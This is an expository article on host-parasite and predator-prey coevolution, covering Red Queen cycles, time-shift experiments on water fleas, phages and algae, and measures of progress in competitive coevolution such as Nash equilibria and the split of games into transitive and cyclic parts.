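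The Red Queen theory of sex depends on fluctuation. A population that reproduces without males can grow up to twice as fast, so biologists need to explain why sex is so common. According to the theory, parasites adapt to the most common host genotypes, and sex reshuffles genes into rare combinations that the parasites do not match. This is useful because a combination that was bad in the past may become good. According to *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, only fluctuation, not escalation, favours sex for this reason, though Buckingham and Ashby note that parasites can sometimes maintain sex without cycles. In Engelstädter and Bonhoeffer's simulations, selection favoured more reshuffling in 6% to 42% of random interactions and opposed it in 21% to 46%, depending on the strength of selection.

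### How costs turn escalation into fluctuation

When resistance and virulence carry no fitness costs, a gene-for-gene arms race escalates. Resistance spreads as long as some parasites are avirulent, and virulence spreads as long as some hosts are resistant. The race can last longer with more genes, but with a single gene on each side it ends once every parasite is virulent, because resistance then no longer protects any host.

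Resistance may lower a host's fitness, for example by slowing its growth, and virulence may make a parasite reproduce less. Suppose resistance lowers a host's fitness 20% as much as an infection does, and virulence lowers a parasite's fitness by 30% of what it gains from infecting a host. Resistance then raises fitness only while fewer than 80% of parasites are virulent, and virulence raises fitness only while more than 30% of hosts are resistant.

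If resistance and virulence both start out rare, resistance spreads first. When more than 30% of hosts are resistant, virulence begins to spread too. When more than 80% of parasites are virulent, resistance seldom works and its disadvantages outweigh its benefits, so the share of resistant hosts falls. Once that share drops below 30%, virulence also does more harm than good to the parasites that carry it, so it declines, and eventually resistance is favoured again. The populations cycle in this way even though, in the gene-for-gene model, resistant hosts can resist more types of parasite than susceptible hosts can, and virulent parasites can infect more types of host than avirulent ones can.

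This loop has a different cause from the one in the matching model. A resistant host is better at avoiding infection by a fixed panel of parasites, and the population improves for part of the cycle. It then loses the improvement because resistance has begun to reduce fitness more than it helps. Superiority in the contest is transitive here, but the hosts do not keep the abilities that beat earlier parasites.

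Costs do not always cause cycles. If resistance costs more than infection does, resistant hosts disappear and the arms race ends. In Song and colleagues' model, cycles require a cost below that level. Buckingham and Ashby report that hosts tend to settle at one intermediate level of resistance if each extra unit costs more than the last. Brockhurst and colleagues write that escalation in traits that many genes control, such as toxin levels, may stop when costs balance benefits, or give way to a period of de-escalation, after which the race can start again.

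It is unclear how often these costs are large enough to matter. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna*, a study of water fleas and a bacterial parasite, found no apparent costs of resistance, which it treats as support for matching alleles, since these can maintain several types without costs. *Tracking costs of virulence in natural populations of the wheat pathogen* notes that researchers have studied the costs of resistance in plants, bacteria and fruit flies, but know little about the costs of virulence to parasites.

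### How cycles end

The equations for the two-type model assume infinite populations, in which a type can become extremely rare and still recover. In a finite population, chance also changes the shares of the types, which is called genetic drift. Each random change moves the populations to a different loop. Nothing in the equations returns them to the earlier loop, so they eventually reach one that passes close to the edge, where one type consists of a few individuals. If those individuals die without offspring, the type is lost and the cycle ends.

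Changes in population size make this happen sooner. Gokhale and colleagues simulated two types of host and two types of parasite, and let each population grow or shrink as a result of infection. Such populations go through booms and crashes, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. The researchers then ran the model again, resetting both populations to their original size at regular intervals.

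With an average population of 1,000, the runs with booms and crashes usually lost a type quickly, while those with constant populations rarely lost one in the period shown. The time to the first loss grew exponentially with population size when that size stayed constant during a run, but hardly grew when it could vary. A large average population gives little protection if numbers regularly crash.

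The type that survives need not have any advantage. In one set of ten runs, most hosts started as type 2 and most parasites as type 1, so most parasites could not infect the common host. But the few type 2 parasites multiplied rapidly and caused large swings in the number of type 2 hosts, which died out in nine of the ten runs.

*How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* (Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen, 2020) compared five versions of the model, with 1,000 runs for each setting. In small and medium populations, cycles generally lasted longer the more tightly the model restricted population size. In larger populations, competition among hosts also made cycles last longer. Competition pulls the populations towards a steady mixture of types while chance pushes them away from it, which can produce a long series of irregular oscillations.

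Costa, Czuppon and Forien (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction*. They modelled two types of predator and two types of prey, with competition within each species, and proved that the cycles are temporary. Either all four types settle at constant numbers, or one species dies out. But their results apply as populations become extremely large, when the effects of chance become negligible. Competition damps the cycles in both models, while chance keeps restarting them in a population of moderate size.

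Buckingham and Ashby warn that models with separate generations tend to overshoot the steady mixture, because each population responds only once per step. The same biological assumptions can give lasting cycles in these models and fading cycles in models where time runs continuously.

In the matching model, hosts do worse when the cycling ends. If type 2 hosts disappear, type 1 parasites take over and every encounter causes an infection, compared with an average of half during the cycle. This lasts until mutation or immigration supplies a new host type that the parasites do not match. Schenk and colleagues added mutation between five types to one of their models and found a mixture of oscillations and sweeps, in which lost types reappeared and set off new cycles.

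Gokhale and colleagues conclude that host-parasite coevolution probably occurs mainly through repeated sweeps, not continuous oscillations. They note that others often call such sweeps "arms race dynamics", which makes them sound like progress. But a new host type will sweep through a population if it is better overall or merely unfamiliar to the parasites, so sweeps alone don't show whether hosts and parasites are escalating or just chasing each other.

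### Prey that learned to forage by fleeing

If the trait in a chase affects only whether host and parasite match, changing it brings no lasting benefit. A host population may evolve so far that none of its ancestral parasites can infect it, but it will still be fully vulnerable to any parasite that matches its new trait value.

Real traits usually do more than one thing, and an experiment with digital organisms suggests this can matter. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with random mutations and compete for resources. The programs lived on a grid of 251 by 251 cells and had to collect food before they could reproduce. At first they moved at random. In one set of 30 runs, mutations could turn organisms into predators that ate the others, and in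 another set they could not. Each run lasted about 19,500 prey generations.

The prey that coevolved with predators became harder to catch, and the rate at which they were attacked fell by about a third over the experiment. Predators from the middle of a run attacked later prey less often than earlier prey, so the prey had improved against a fixed set of opponents. Later predators attacked prey from the middle of the run more often than earlier predators did, so the predators had improved too.

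Part of this was ordinary escalation. By the end, 9.4% of actions depended on sensory information in prey that had evolved with predators, compared with 5.0% in prey that had evolved alone. But in the second quarter of the runs, prey kept getting harder to catch while their use of information hardly changed. Wagner and colleagues infer that the prey were trying out different behaviours of about the same complexity, which they call a strategy chase. Populations with predators also went through a much wider range of behaviours, measured by how often they moved and turned. The prey ended up moving less than they had at their peak, so this was not simply a race for speed.

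Wagner and colleagues made prey that had evolved with predators compete for food against prey that had evolved without them, in new environments with no predators. Each population faced all 30 populations of the other kind. Populations that had evolved with predators ended up in the majority in a median of 23.5 of their 30 contests, compared with 7 for those that had evolved alone. The advantage was larger when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate. The overall result is surprising because the prey that had evolved alone had always lived in predator-free environments.

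The researchers then made the prey unable to sense food. This reduced fitness by about 10% in prey that had evolved with predators, but hardly at all in the others. Evolution had probably reused parts of the programs for sensing and avoiding predators in programs for sensing and approaching food.

This result counts against the view that chasing produces no absolute progress, because collecting food is the same task whatever the predators do. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Use of information also increased during the chase, so the chase alone may not have caused the gain. Wagner and colleagues also compared coevolving predators with no predators, a comparison that cannot separate the effect of a chase from the effect of being prey. They did not examine how much each side was responding to the other. By "chase" they mean that populations explored equally complex strategies,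 whereas Brockhurst and colleagues mean that an attacker follows its victim's traits.

The benefit also depended on the two tasks sharing instructions for sensing and turning. These could help an organism avoid a predator or find food, so a behaviour that evolved for escape could still be useful after the predators had gone. In the matching-alleles model, a host's type affects only which parasite can infect it, so chasing could not produce this kind of gain.

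## Time-shift experiments on living organisms

Some small organisms make Dawkins's time-machine test possible. Laboratory bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called bacteriophages or phages, survive freezing. Water fleas lay dormant eggs that can hatch after decades in pond mud, and the spores of some of their parasites last as long. In a time-shift experiment, biologists revive hosts and parasites from several dates and expose each group of hosts to parasites from its past, present and future.

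A time-shift experiment tests one population from a single date against another population from several dates, and it measures change only in the population sampled at several dates. If water fleas from 1995 catch more infections from parasites of 2000 than from parasites of 1990, the parasites have improved against those water fleas, but the water fleas may not have evolved at all. To find out whether the hosts improved, researchers have to test hosts from several dates against the same parasites. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. Biologists infected one standard line of rabbits with virus strains from different years, and tested wild rabbits from different years against standard strains. By testing both populations from several dates against each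 other, researchers can fill in part of the payoff matrix, much as they do in simulations with stored champions.

### The patterns that escalation and fluctuation predict

The running model can represent escalation between hosts and parasites if another trait, such as toxin strength, replaces speed. Suppose a parasite infects a host whenever its trait value is higher than the host's, and both populations' mean values rise by 0.015 standard deviations per generation. Parasites then always infect hosts of their own generation in 50% of encounters. Parasites from 40 generations later are 0.6 standard deviations ahead and infect in 66% of encounters, while parasites from 40 generations earlier infect in 34%. Hosts do best against past parasites and worst against future ones, and the contrast grows with the time separating host and parasite.

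For fluctuation, Gandon and colleagues approximate the two-type matching cycle with sine waves. The shares of type 1 hosts and type 1 parasites at time t are

h(t) = 1/2 + A sin(Bt)

p(t) = 1/2 + A′ sin(Bt − C).

A and A′ are the sizes of the swings, the cycle lasts T = 2π/B generations, and C is the parasites' lag behind the hosts. Suppose researchers test hosts against parasites from D generations later (D is negative for earlier parasites) and pool each sample over G generations. The average infection rate is then

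W = 1/2 + AA′ cos(C − BD) × [sin(BG/2)/(BG/2)]².

The cosine makes infection rise and fall as the time shift grows. The factor in square brackets equals 1 for samples from a single generation and makes this variation smaller when samples cover longer periods.

The table compares escalation to two cycles, each 160 generations long, in which type 1's share of each population varies between 10% and 90%. The parasites are 40 generations behind the hosts in one cycle and 20 in the other.

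| Source of the parasites | Escalation | Cycle, lag of 40 generations | Cycle, lag of 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 generations earlier | 4% | 50% | 61% |
| 80 generations earlier | 20% | 50% | 39% |
| 40 generations earlier | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| Same generation | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 40 generations later | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| 80 generations later | 80% | 50% | 39% |
| 160 generations later | 96% | 50% | 61% |

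With shifts of 40 generations, escalation and the cycle with the longer lag give the same three numbers. Parasites in the cycle are still catching up with the hosts of the test date, so later parasites are, for a while, better at infecting those hosts. Their infectivity on those hosts falls only after they have caught up. If the lag is a quarter of a cycle, infection keeps rising across parasites taken from a quarter-cycle before the test date to a quarter-cycle after it. Researchers cannot distinguish an arms race from a cycle with an experiment confined to that window, and they seldom know beforehand how long a cycle lasts.

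When the lag is shorter, infection can be highest among contemporaries. Gandon and colleagues show that contemporary parasites do better than both earlier and later ones only if

C/π < D/T < 1 − C/π.

If the lag is an eighth of a cycle, the shift must be between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle. If the lag is a quarter-cycle or more, no shift satisfies the condition. A peak among contemporaries therefore suggests that the parasites adapt faster than the hosts, perhaps because they have shorter generations, face stronger selection or vary more.

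A chase can also produce a pattern of resistance that escalation would not. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* models a virus and the defective copies of it that multiply at its expense. In earlier experiments, vesicular stomatitis virus best resisted defective particles from its recent past but remained susceptible to those from its distant past and its future. If the virus had been accumulating resistance, it would have resisted the oldest particles too. The model reproduces the pattern with a cyclical chase, in which the virus can become susceptible again to particles it had long since escaped.

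### Water fleas and parasites from pond mud

For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium. The pond contains the water flea *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops infected water fleas from reproducing. Each two-centimetre layer covered about two to four years, and the deepest was roughly 29 to 39 years old. These dates are approximate because the researchers assumed that mud built up at a constant rate.

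Decaestecker and colleagues hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above. Past parasites infected 55% of hosts on average, contemporary parasites 65%, and future parasites 57%. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of the 13 layers tested and better than future ones in 11. The overall effect of the time shift was only just significant (P = 0.05), and it came from the first of two experiments, in which most layers supplied three parasite isolates. In that experiment, the odds of infection were 1.87 times as high with contemporary parasites as with past ones, and 1.71 times as high as with future ones. The second experiment used one isolate per layer and found no significant effect. The researchers suspect that large differences between isolates obscured it.

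Under simple escalation, parasites from the layer above should have infected hosts best, so it would not produce a peak among contemporaries. But the peak does not show that old types came back, because the same three averages could arise if both sides kept evolving new types. The experiment compared only neighbouring layers, and longer time shifts could have shown whether infectivity rose again.

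A sediment layer may hold 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In Decaestecker and colleagues' simulations of a matching model, parasites from the near future were the most infective when samples covered a few generations, but contemporary parasites were when samples covered 11. They attributed the change to averaging across generations. Gandon and colleagues disagree, because wider samples in the simulations also meant a longer time shift. According to their formula, averaging only flattens the pattern, while the longer time shift changes its shape. Samples that cover half a cycle reduce the swings in infectivity to 41% of their full size, and samples that cover a whole cycle remove them. Failing to find a time-shift effect is therefore weak evidence against coevolution. An earlier study of water fleas at another site, with a shift of one year, found no such effect.

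When hosts and parasites came from the same layer, the infection rate showed no trend from the oldest layer to the newest. Yet parasites from newer layers produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more, which looks like progress in a trait other than infectivity. Decaestecker and colleagues also report, without giving the data, that randomly isolated parasites showed no such increase in spore production on a standard set of hosts. They offer this as evidence that old spores had not deteriorated. Because the standard hosts were the same for all the parasites, the result also suggests that newer parasites were better only at exploiting the hosts of their own time.

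### Bacteria and phages

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported the best-known case of escalation in 2002. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage, regularly transferring samples to fresh medium. According to Gandon and colleagues, phages from two transfers earlier infected the bacteria less often than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected them more often. Two transfers are only about 14 bacterial generations, so a slow cycle could also produce this result. But Buckling and Rainey also tested shifts of up to 30 transfers, or about 210 generations, and the pattern still fitted escalation. If the phages lagged by a quarter-cycle, a cycle would have to last at least 840 generations to produce this pattern.

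Such gains can be large in relative terms even when infection remains rare. *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* reports a later experiment with *Pseudomonas* in which the chance of infection was 0.05% for phages from day 4, 0.4% for phages from day 8 and 1.5% for phages from day 12. Phages had improved against bacteria from any given date, and those from day 12 were thirty times as infective as those from day 4.

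Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) found that the arms race between *P. fluorescens* and its phage slowed over time, while fluctuations in individual types continued throughout and became more important. Their paper, *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined tests of infectivity and resistance with sequences of the phage's tail fibre gene, which affects which bacteria the phage can infect. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes the same shift in a sixty-round study of this pair. Short experiments may therefore show escalation that is only the first phase of a longer process.

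Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of fitness that grew as phages evolved to infect more types of bacteria and bacteria evolved to resist more types of phage. This loss may matter more when nutrients are scarce. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) studied the effect of nutrients both in theory and in coevolving bacteria and viruses, and found less fluctuation when nutrients were plentiful. They also note that resistance to many types of phage reduces bacterial fitness much more in the harsher environment of soil than in a rich laboratory medium.

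Gómez and Buckling (2011) released marked bacteria into a soil community and later recovered them. The bacteria resisted contemporary phages better than past or future ones. For water fleas, by contrast, contemporary parasites were the most dangerous. In the sine-wave model, the bacterial result requires parasites to lag by more than a quarter of a cycle, so the bacteria probably adapted faster than the phages. The result could arise because resistance reduces fitness in other ways. Gómez and Buckling think this reduction prevented the bacteria from evolving high levels of resistance in soil, and that the fluctuation could continue indefinitely.

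According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, phages on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier. They had lost some of their ability to infect old hosts, whereas laboratory phages have more often become better at infecting both old and new hosts.

Time-shift experiments also leave out contests that end early. *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution* argues that laboratory bacteria often win outright by losing or changing the surface molecule that phages attach to. A phage such as T4 can take more than seven years to evolve a way around this. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, only *Ochrobactrum* and its phage survived together for eight weeks both as an isolated pair and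 in a mixed community, so the researchers could study coevolution only in that pair. The published cases of escalation come from pairs that stayed matched long enough to escalate, so we can infer little from them about how often a new contest would.

### Algal blooms

Blanquart, Valero and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for parasite-mediated selection during short-lasting toxic algal blooms*, looked for coevolution over a much shorter period in the toxic single-celled alga *Alexandrium minutum*. Its blooms in the two French estuaries they studied last about a month, or roughly ten generations. On different dates, they isolated 115 strains of the alga and 37 strains of two single-celled parasite species, and they ran 3,711 infection tests.

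In the Rance estuary, the share of tests in which the alga resisted infection rose from about 60% to 80% in ten days as the parasite became more common, though the trend was not significant (p = 0.082). The parasite did not respond, perhaps because it had too little variation for selection to act on. In the Penzé estuary, resistance rose and fell. Each parasite species produced strains that could infect every host strain tested, but less infectious strains later replaced them. Contemporary parasites tended to do better than earlier or later ones, but the effect was not significant for either species (p = 0.06 and p = 0.096).

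Blanquart and colleagues infer that the Penzé populations fluctuated and that high infectivity reduced the parasites' fitness in other ways. If so, the parasites became less infective because of these side effects, even though infectivity still helped them exploit their hosts. But Blanquart and colleagues suggest that the parasites may instead have switched to other algae as the bloom ended, which would have weakened selection for infecting *A. minutum*. The study had few parasite strains from each date and covered only a month, so part of a longer cycle could look like a trend.

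Blanquart and colleagues also treat the predictions more cautiously than Gandon and colleagues do. If later parasites are better at infecting every host, the parasite's date alone can account for the rise in infection. They therefore fitted host date, parasite date and time shift together, and they warn that escalation need not leave a separate time-shift effect. It should instead appear as steady trends in resistance and infectivity, which they did not find in the Penzé.

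*The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* reports a less direct test, without time shifts, on the same alga and a related parasite. The researchers crossed nine clones of the alga with ten clones of the parasite to see whether the ranking of the clones depended on their opponents. Changes in ranking accounted for about 79% of the interaction affecting the alga's fitness and about 76% of that affecting the parasite's. The researchers conclude that the pair is more likely to cycle than to escalate. The infection patterns in the French estuaries suggest the opposite, because the hosts that a narrow parasite could infect were largely a subset of those that a broader one could, as in a gene-for-gene contest. The French populations would cycle only if high infectivity reduced the parasites' fitness in other ways.

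The study of the nine algal clones found no sign that resistant clones grew more slowly than others when uninfected. But nine clones can reveal only a strong relationship between resistance and growth, and the researchers grew them in a medium much richer than seawater, which can hide differences in growth.

### Old enemies and strangers

A host that adapts to its current parasites can remain vulnerable to earlier ones. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient infected with hepatitis C in 1977. Blood plasma taken in 1990 contained no antibodies that could neutralise either the 1977 strain or the 1990 strain. Plasma taken a year later could neutralise the 1990 strain but still not the 1977 one.

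Even when a population keeps its advantage over past enemies, as the *Pseudomonas* phages did for a few hundred generations, its progress may not extend beyond the single lineage those enemies belong to. Researchers tested coevolved phages of *P. fluorescens* on many other strains of the same species. All the phages could infect a wider range of variants of their original host strain than their ancestor could, but none could infect any of the other strains.

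The two estuaries give more support for absolute progress, at least in the parasites. One of the parasite species lives in the Penzé but not in the Rance, about 170 kilometres away. Strains of this species that could infect more Penzé hosts were usually better at infecting Rance hosts too, and the number of Penzé hosts a strain could infect accounted for 69% of the variation in how well it infected Rance hosts. The same did not hold for the alga. How well a host strain resisted Penzé strains of the other parasite species accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how well it resisted the Rance strains.

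Phages can also acquire a new host. In *Oxidative stress constrains evolution of bacteriophage host-range diversity*, Meynard-Doumenc, Lamy-Besnier and colleagues (2026) grew three strains of *Escherichia coli* for ten days with a phage that could infect only two of them. The phage population evolved the ability to infect the third, which the original phage could not attach to. The researchers tested 2,880 phage clones on the original strains, and compared phages and bacteria from days 4, 7 and 10 in 1,728 time-shift tests. Phages isolated on the new host were specialised on it and averaged about 40% infectivity, compared with more than 85% for phages isolated on the other two strains in cultures without added hydrogen peroxide. Adding hydrogen peroxide, which stresses bacterial cells, favoured phages with a narrower range and sped up the evolution of resistance in the bacteria. All three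 bacterial strains survived throughout, so the specialists did not lose infectivity because the other hosts had disappeared. The phage population could infect more strains than its ancestor, but the phages that had gained the new host were, on average, worse at infecting the old ones.

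## What counts as absolute progress

Whether the phages that gained a new *E. coli* host had improved depends on which bacteria we test them on and how we combine the results. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that any claim that one individual is better than another requires a set of reference opponents and a rule for comparing scores against them.

A direct contest is not enough to show which of two individuals is better. Miconi imagines an individual A that beats everybody except Z, while Z loses to everybody except A. Z beats A, but hardly anybody would want an evolutionary algorithm to replace A with Z.

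### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress. In each case we test new individuals and their ancestors against the same opponents, and progress means that the new individuals do better. The kinds differ in who the opponents are:

- Local progress is improvement against the current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against all the opponents that the population has met so far.
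- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

Natural selection directly favours only local progress. Local progress need not bring historical progress, and historical progress need not bring global progress. Suppose that a prey population has met two types of predator in the past and faces a third now, and that five other types are possible but have never evolved. This invented table gives the share of attacks that each type of prey survives:

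| | Past predator 1 | Past predator 2 | Current predator | Each of the five unmet predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Newcomer A | 30% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Newcomer B | 80% | 80% | 70% | 20% |

Both newcomers do better than the ancestor against the current predator, so replacing the ancestor with either one is local progress. Against the three predators the population has met, the ancestor survives 60% of attacks on average, A survives 43% and B survives 77%, so only B makes historical progress. Against all eight possible predators, the ancestor averages 54%, A 48% and B 41%, so neither newcomer makes global progress.

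Experiments with robots have shown the same gap between historical and global progress. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved simulated predators and prey in two ways. In one version, each robot faced only a recent champion from the other side. In the other, it also faced stored champions from earlier generations. The stored champions made historical progress steadier, but in some conditions the robots that evolved with them lost to those that evolved without them.

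Historical progress becomes global progress once a population has met nearly every possible opponent, but no real search gets that far. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). Researchers can therefore only estimate global progress. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, for example, tests champions against opponents from separate evolutionary runs.

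### Four solution concepts

In the prey table, the better type was the one with the higher average survival, and a different rule could have given a different answer. The computer scientist Sevan Ficici, whose work Miconi summarises, uses the term "solution concept" for a rule that divides a set of strategies into solutions and non-solutions. Ficici complained that researchers had run coevolutionary algorithms for years without saying which rule they had in mind.

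The concepts are easiest to compare in symmetric zero-sum games, where both players choose from the same strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which v beats w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Four common concepts are:

- Best average score: a solution has the highest average margin over all the opponents in the set.
- Best worst case: a solution's worst result is at least as good as the worst result of any other strategy.
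- Nash equilibrium: a solution is a strategy that no other strategy can beat. (In games that are not zero-sum, the condition is that nothing scores better against the strategy than the strategy scores against itself.)
- Pareto dominance: one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The solutions are the strategies that nothing dominates.

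In rock-paper-scissors, each move loses to another, so a Nash equilibrium exists only if players can use mixed strategies, which choose moves at random with fixed probabilities. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent.

Exploitability is the margin by which the best possible opponent wins:

E(v) = max φ(w, v), taken over all opponents w.

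If a win counts as 1, rock has an exploitability of 1 because paper beats it, while the equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. Exploitability is never negative, because any strategy ties against a copy of itself. The strategy with the best worst case has the lowest exploitability. When players can mix, that lowest value is zero, so the best worst case and the Nash equilibrium coincide. They differ when each player has to commit to a single strategy, as an animal with one kind of shell does.

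A strategy with zero exploitability may still be bad at winning. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium becomes trivial if players can force a tie. A player who always does so cannot lose, but cannot beat even the weakest opponent. Exploitability is also hard to measure, because any opponent we find gives only a lower bound. For example, human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, after its training had finished.

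### Verdicts that a search has to reverse

Ficici considered a search that remembers every strategy it has found and recomputes the solution after each discovery. He called a solution concept monotonic if a strategy that stops being a solution during such a search can never become one again. More exactly, a strategy that is a solution for one set of strategies and for a larger set containing that set must also be a solution for every set in between.

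Suppose that B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A beats C by 3, and that the search finds them in alphabetical order. After it finds A and B, B has both the better average and the better worst case. When it finds C, the averages become 2/3 for A and −1/3 for each of the others, and the worst results become −1 for A, −2 for B and −3 for C. A is now the best strategy by both measures, which reverses the earlier ranking of A and B.

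This reversal cannot happen with Nash equilibrium. A is the equilibrium until the search finds B, which beats it. Because the search keeps B permanently, A can never again be unbeaten. Once the search finds C, the equilibrium is a mixture that plays A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. The same reasoning applies to any strategy, mixed or not. Ficici proved that Nash equilibrium is monotonic and that best average score is not. He also proved that Pareto dominance is monotonic if the search leaves out newcomers whose scores are identical to those of an existing solution.

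Miconi describes monotonicity as the property that historical progress implies global progress. This is too strong if global progress means a better average or lower exploitability. In the example, B replaces A as the equilibrium, yet B's average against all three strategies is lower than A's, and its exploitability is 2 while A's is 1. Monotonicity guarantees only that the search will not go back to A.

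Even that much takes a lot of computation, because the search must keep every strategy and test each newcomer against all of them. Mixed strategies are awkward to use, and Miconi asks how far we would trust a robot that chose its method at random before each task. Pareto dominance often leaves most strategies unranked, since a weak strategy remains a solution if it is the best reply to just one opponent. In some experiments, Ficici and Jordan Pollack found that more than 75% of the strategies they had explored were not dominated by any other. Miconi concludes that best average score may still be the most practical choice.

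### Skill and cycles in the same game

Some games are contests of skill and others go round in circles, but most combine the two. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

In the transitive part, f gives each strategy a rating, and the margin is the difference between two ratings. The cyclic part, c, averages to zero for every strategy, so what a strategy gains from it against some opponents, it loses against others. When there are finitely many strategies and all count equally, f(v) is v's average margin against the whole set, and c is what remains of the margin after subtracting the transitive part.

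Give strategies 1, 2 and 3 skills of 0, 1 and 2. Then add a cycle of size c, so that 2 gains c over 1, 3 gains c over 2, and 1 gains c over 3. These are the margins for the strategy in each row:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 − c | c − 2 | −1 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 + c | 0 | −1 − c | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 − c | 1 + c | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds c once and subtracts it once, so the row averages are −1, 0 and 1 whatever c is. If a population starts with strategy 1, switches to 2 and then to 3, each new strategy beats the one before it by 1 + c. But strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by only 2 − c, so when c is greater than 2, strategy 1 beats strategy 3.

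The solutions depend on the concept and on the size of the cycle:

| Solution concept | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best worst case, single strategies only | 3 | 3 | 3, which loses to 1 by 3 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 3 | 40% strategy 1, 20% strategy 2, 40% strategy 3 |
| Pareto dominance | 3 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Measured by average score, the population makes global progress at both steps for any value of c. Measured by worst case with c = 5, the switch from strategy 1 to 2 makes no progress because both have an exploitability of 6, but the switch to 3 reduces exploitability to 3. Under Pareto dominance with c = 5, no strategy is better than any other. The Nash equilibrium uses strategy 1 as often as strategy 3, so a population that has discarded strategy 1 cannot play the equilibrium. If selection keeps favouring whatever beats the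 present population, strategy 1 will return and the cycle will start again. With c below 2, the population stops at strategy 3.

Both switches are local progress, but whether they are historical progress is less clear. When 3 appears, the population has met 1 and 2. Against those two, 3 averages 1.5 and 2 averages (1 + c)/2, so 3 is better only if c is less than 2. If we also count 3 among the opponents met, 3 averages 1 and 2 averages 0, so 3 is better for any c. An experimenter could easily choose whether to count 3 without noticing that the choice can change the result.

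The average score also depends on how many times each strategy is counted. With c = 5, if the set contains two identical copies of strategy 1, the averages become −0.75 for each copy, 1.5 for strategy 2 and 0 for strategy 3. Strategy 2 now has the highest average, although the extra copy adds no new way to play. The Nash equilibrium is unchanged, except that the two copies share strategy 1's 40%. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point using rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors: redundant strategies change the table of results but not what a population can do.

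A strategy that seems obsolete may belong to a cycle that we have only partly observed. For example, anybody who had seen only strategies 1 and 2 would have dismissed 1 because it loses to 2 by 6, but 1 becomes valuable once 3 appears.

Balduzzi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the progress of whole populations. Each of two populations chooses its best mixture of strategies against the other, and the resulting margin is their relative performance. With c = 5, a population that has only strategy 3 loses by 3 to a population that has all three strategies, because the second can play strategy 1. Adding strategies without dropping any never lowers a population's relative performance against any opponent. Evolving populations seldom keep all their strategies, however, because selection removes those that currently do badly.

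A large cyclic part does not prove that a game contains cycles. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) applies the same split to any table of pairwise advantages, and notes that an advantage could be a win probability minus one half or the logarithm of the odds of winning. The size of the cyclic part depends on which measure we use. Suppose the strongest of three chess players beats the middle one 88% of the time, the middle one beats the weakest 88% of the time, and the strongest beats the weakest 98% of the time. These figures fit the Elo rating system, so the cyclic part is zero if we measure advantage by log-odds. If we measure it by win probability minus one half, the strongest player's margin over the weakest is 0.48, but the difference between their average scores is 0.57. The cyclic part accounts for the gap of about 0.09, even though the stronger player is the favourite in every pairing.

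### Do real games look like spinning tops?

In the worked example the cycle is equally strong at every level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2020 that in real games the amount of cycling varies with skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. In their model, there is little cycling at the lowest levels of play, much more in the middle, and little again at the highest levels.

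"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues from what makes a game worth playing. Players who practise should start to beat those who don't, which requires a strong transitive part. A good game also allows several styles of play, some of which beat others, and this produces cycles. Styles matter less among the strongest players, whose results depend mostly on skill. Cycles are also rare among the weakest players, because few strategies lose to everything.

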